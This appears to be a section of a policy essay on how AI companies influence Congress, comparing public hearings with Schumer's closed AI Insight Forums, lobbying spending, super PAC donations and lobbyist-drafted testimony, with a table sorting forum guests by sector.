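If Altman first persuaded senators in private to consider licences for powerful models, his testimony in May 2023 only made the idea public. A sceptic could say the same of almost any witness and conclude that public testimony is the least important way to influence a bill. The Los Angeles Times column *Your drug lobby at work*, about a 2016 hearing on drug prices, argued that hearings "aren't designed to elicit information" and only let each special interest put itself on the record.

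### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that hearings were too slow and the wrong format for AI (Axios, 2023). With three other senators, two of them Republicans, he held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December. The press and public could not attend, and only the four hosts could ask questions, according to MeriTalk. More than 65 senators came to the first forum. One of them, Elizabeth Warren, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*).

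The hosts did publish the guest lists. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives 165 guests, while the appendix to the final report by the hosts, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, has 174 entries. The difference is entirely in the first forum, where the appendix names 31 people and Miller counted 22. Some of the extra names are second guests from the same organisation, such as Tesla. Five people appear twice. The table sorts all 174 entries by the rule used for hearings.

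| Forum | Entries | Industry | Academic | Civil society | Government and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaugural | 31 | 18 (58%) | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Innovation | 21 | 8 (38%) | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Workforce | 15 | 4 (27%) | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| High-impact uses | 16 | 9 (56%) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Elections | 18 | 5 (28%) | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Privacy and liability | 16 | 3 (19%) | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 (53%) | 1 | 7 | 1 |
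| AI risks | 17 | 7 (41%) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| National security | 21 | 10 (48%) | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| **Total** | **174** | **74 (43%)** | **22 (13%)** | **70 (40%)** | **8 (5%)** |

The closed forums drew a broader range of participants than Blumenthal's public hearings, where industry had 52% of the seats and civil society had at most one witness. Unions took 16 places at the forums (9%), about four times their usual share at hearings. Seven of the 21 witnesses on Leach's list also attended a forum.

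But these totals make the forums look more balanced than they were, because fewer senators came to later ones. Industry had its largest share at the first forum, which about two-thirds of the Senate attended. The forum on AI risks, whose guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drew only two senators besides the hosts. Committee staff may have partly made up for the missing senators. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company, told Lazzaro that about 80 congressional staff were taking notes at the seventh forum.

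Capps also defended the closed doors, because no senator was playing to the cameras. But the guests still had their own interests. Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking each guest how likely AI was to end in catastrophe, and Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with money at stake. Without a transcript, the public can't check whether he was right.

The hosts published their conclusions, a 31-page "roadmap", in May 2024. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI innovation. According to the hosts' summary, everyone at the second forum had agreed on spending at least that much. The forum may have won the proposal more support, but the figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had finished its work in 2021 under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive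 of Google. The commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, was a guest at the second forum.

The roadmap mostly left it to committees to consider rules for AI companies. For example, it asked them to work out when the law should require tests before a model's release, without taking a position on whether such tests should ever be required. It did support a comprehensive federal privacy law. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) found that most reactions were negative, although the head of IBM, a guest at the first forum, praised the document. Congress passed no general AI law afterwards, so in that respect the forums achieved no more than hearings.

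Other formats fall between a hearing and a private meeting. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held in April 2026 with AI executives, academics and think tanks. Robert Atkinson, who leads a technology think tank, spoke there and had also attended the 2023 forum on work, but a count of hearing witnesses would miss both appearances.

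### Dinners, briefings and lobbyists

Executives and lobbyists also talk to members in much smaller groups. According to the AI Now Institute, Sarah Myers West, who helps run it, thought the friendly tone of Altman's first hearing showed how well events like his private dinner with lawmakers had worked. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists briefing members and staff with slides and papers. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC that this lobbying was why no bill to regulate AI was moving.

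That claim is hard to test because lobbyists benefit from a reputation for stopping bills, and most bills die anyway. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counts at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress by October 2026, and committees could have taken up only a fraction of them.

Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. That was nearly 170% more than three years earlier. The count includes people who worked on data centres or driverless vehicles, and anyone who reported such work even once. Software and services companies employed 30% of them, so most represented other kinds of organisation, including banks, hospitals and manufacturers.

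Clients paid lobbying firms almost $130 million in 2025 for work that involved AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This total leaves out companies' own lobbyists but counts the whole fee when AI was only one of several subjects, so actual spending on AI lobbying could be higher or lower. Some spending is never made public. For example, the lobbying firm Forbes Tate helps TurbineOne, a military AI company, with its AI messaging, but does not have to disclose the fee because it is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne.

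OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, POGO found. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in those months. These figures cover everything the companies lobbied on. For instance, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) says Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and cyber-security as well as AI safety standards. They met White House officials as well as members of both chambers.

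Comparing lobbyists with witnesses supports the sceptic. In early 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google, had 88 lobbyists and Meta had 86, the most among the six large AI and technology companies that Fortune (2026) examined. Neither company had a current employee among the witnesses at Blumenthal's six hearings or the six in the 2025–26 tally, though Alphabet did send a witness from YouTube to the hearing on the NO FAKES Act. Resemble AI, a small company that works on deepfakes, was represented at the twelve hearings, so counting witnesses there would rank it above Meta in influence.

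Groups that want limits on AI also pay lobbyists. The RIAA, which wants stronger protection against AI copying, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, testified beside Martina McBride that May, but the success he described to Bloomberg Government was a "grand evolution" in the Trump administration's views on the industry's issues over the second half of the year.

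### Election money and a White House lunch

Election spending involves larger sums. By late September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of these groups are super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, or "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors.

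The donors wanted different laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by people from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. But Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in November and pro-safety groups did well. Super PAC spending can still hurt a bill even when it fails to win an election, because a lawmaker who sees a colleague attacked may decide not to sponsor one.

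The White House lunch of 29 September 2026 shows how far from the committees the main decisions can be made. Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and suggested that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". On the same day, Roll Call reported, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create a safety board with enforceable standards and require developers to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill, and said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

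Hawley's hearing on rogue agents the next day had five witnesses, none of them from a frontier developer. By then, the executives had agreed on their commitments with the president, and the Speaker was citing the industry's principles as a reason for patience. It seems unlikely that the witnesses could have said anything to change that.

### When lobbyists write the testimony

Hearings and lobbying overlap, because lobbyists also help prepare testimony. At the 2016 drug-price hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard from the head of the Immune Deficiency Foundation, a patients' charity, and from a doctor who represented rheumatologists. Both opposed a plan to reduce doctors' financial incentive to use expensive drugs. A Democrat on the committee noticed that more than two pages of their written statements were identical. Hart Health Strategies, a lobbying firm that also worked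 for drug companies, had prepared both statements. The firm blamed a clerical error made in haste.

Something similar happened to the same committee at a hearing on methane rules in early 2024. The subcommittee's chair, Bill Johnson, introduced small oil and gas producers by saying, "These companies are not 'Big Oil'". But E&E News found that the files of two witnesses' statements listed the same oil lobbyist, Christopher Kearney, as their author. One of the two, Michael Oestmann, said that a trade association had asked him to testify and that Kearney, its lobbyist, had then sent him talking points. He kept some of the wording and added his own, and said, "I believe all that with all my heart."

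Oestmann's defence is reasonable. Few small businesses or charities know how to write for a committee, and a witness can agree with words that someone else drafted. But when someone else drafts the testimony, the witness's affiliation can mislead, and better sorting would not fix that. The charity's witness would count as civil society in every table of witnesses here, although a firm with drug-company clients had prepared the statement. The forums have a milder version of this problem. Schmidt counts as civil society because he represented a non-profit he had founded, the Special Competitive Studies Project. So does Michèle Flournoy, because the appendix lists her at a think tank, although Miller lists her first at WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm.

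Neither case of shared testimony concerned AI. Researchers could look for other cases by using plagiarism software to compare witnesses' statements with each other, rather than with bills as Lerner did, and by checking the author named in each file. Committees could also ask witnesses who helped write their testimony. The House disclosure form covers government money and outside posts but does not require witnesses to disclose this help.

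Lobbyists draft bills as well. In October 2013 the House passed a bill to loosen a rule on banks' trading in derivatives, and 70 of its 85 lines reflected suggestions from Citigroup, according to NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill*. Dan Kildee, a Democrat, voted for it in the Financial Services Committee without knowing who had written it, then against it on the floor after newspapers obtained the draft. Congress enacted a similar provision in December 2014 as part of a large spending bill. If a Citigroup executive had testified for the 2013 bill, text-matching software would have found shared language and might have attributed it to the testimony.

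Nick Allard, a lobbyist, told NHPR that it doesn't matter who wrote the words of a bill, because the members who propose it must defend it. His argument holds only if those members understand the bill. Lee Drutman, a former banking policy staffer, described congressional staff as stretched so thin that lobbyists could offer them a bill, talking points and a list of co-sponsors together. AI adds to the strain on these offices, which have not had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1995.

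Lobbying and testimony overlapped on the NO FAKES Act. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA and Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association argued about the draft at the seventh forum in November 2023. Sheffner told Miller that his association was already "working productively" with the sponsors' staff on changes. Both men testified on the same draft in April 2024.

### What a public hearing adds

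The sceptic is probably right that a company with good access rarely needs a hearing to get its views across, but hearings are still useful because they do things a private meeting can't.

Public hearings leave a record that other people can use. Altman asked for licences in 2023 and called mandatory approval disastrous in 2025, and the change is plain only because he said both things in public. Senators could also question him, and Marcus could point out that he had avoided a question. At the first forum, everyone reportedly raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. But nobody can hold Zuckerberg or Musk to that answer in any detail, because the public does not know what role they had in mind. Still, Altman's reversal did not stop the May 2025 panel from being friendly.

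People without lobbyists can also testify at hearings. None of the 174 places at the forums seems to have gone to someone invited because AI had harmed them or their family, whereas three parents testified at Hawley's chatbot hearing. William Saunders, with no organisation behind him, told senators about weak security at OpenAI. Such people still need a committee chair to invite them, and the parents' allies included well-established groups. But without a hearing, bereaved parents would seldom get private access to lawmakers, such as a dinner with sixty of them.

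Lobbyists recruit witnesses and write their statements, which suggests that hearings have some value to lobbyists. This takes little effort, so it doesn't show that the value is large. Federal lobbying reports would allow a better test because they often name the bills involved. Among organisations that lobbied on the same AI bill, a researcher could compare those that also testified with those that did not. If both groups got their requested changes equally often, testifying probably added little for organisations that could already afford a lobbyist.
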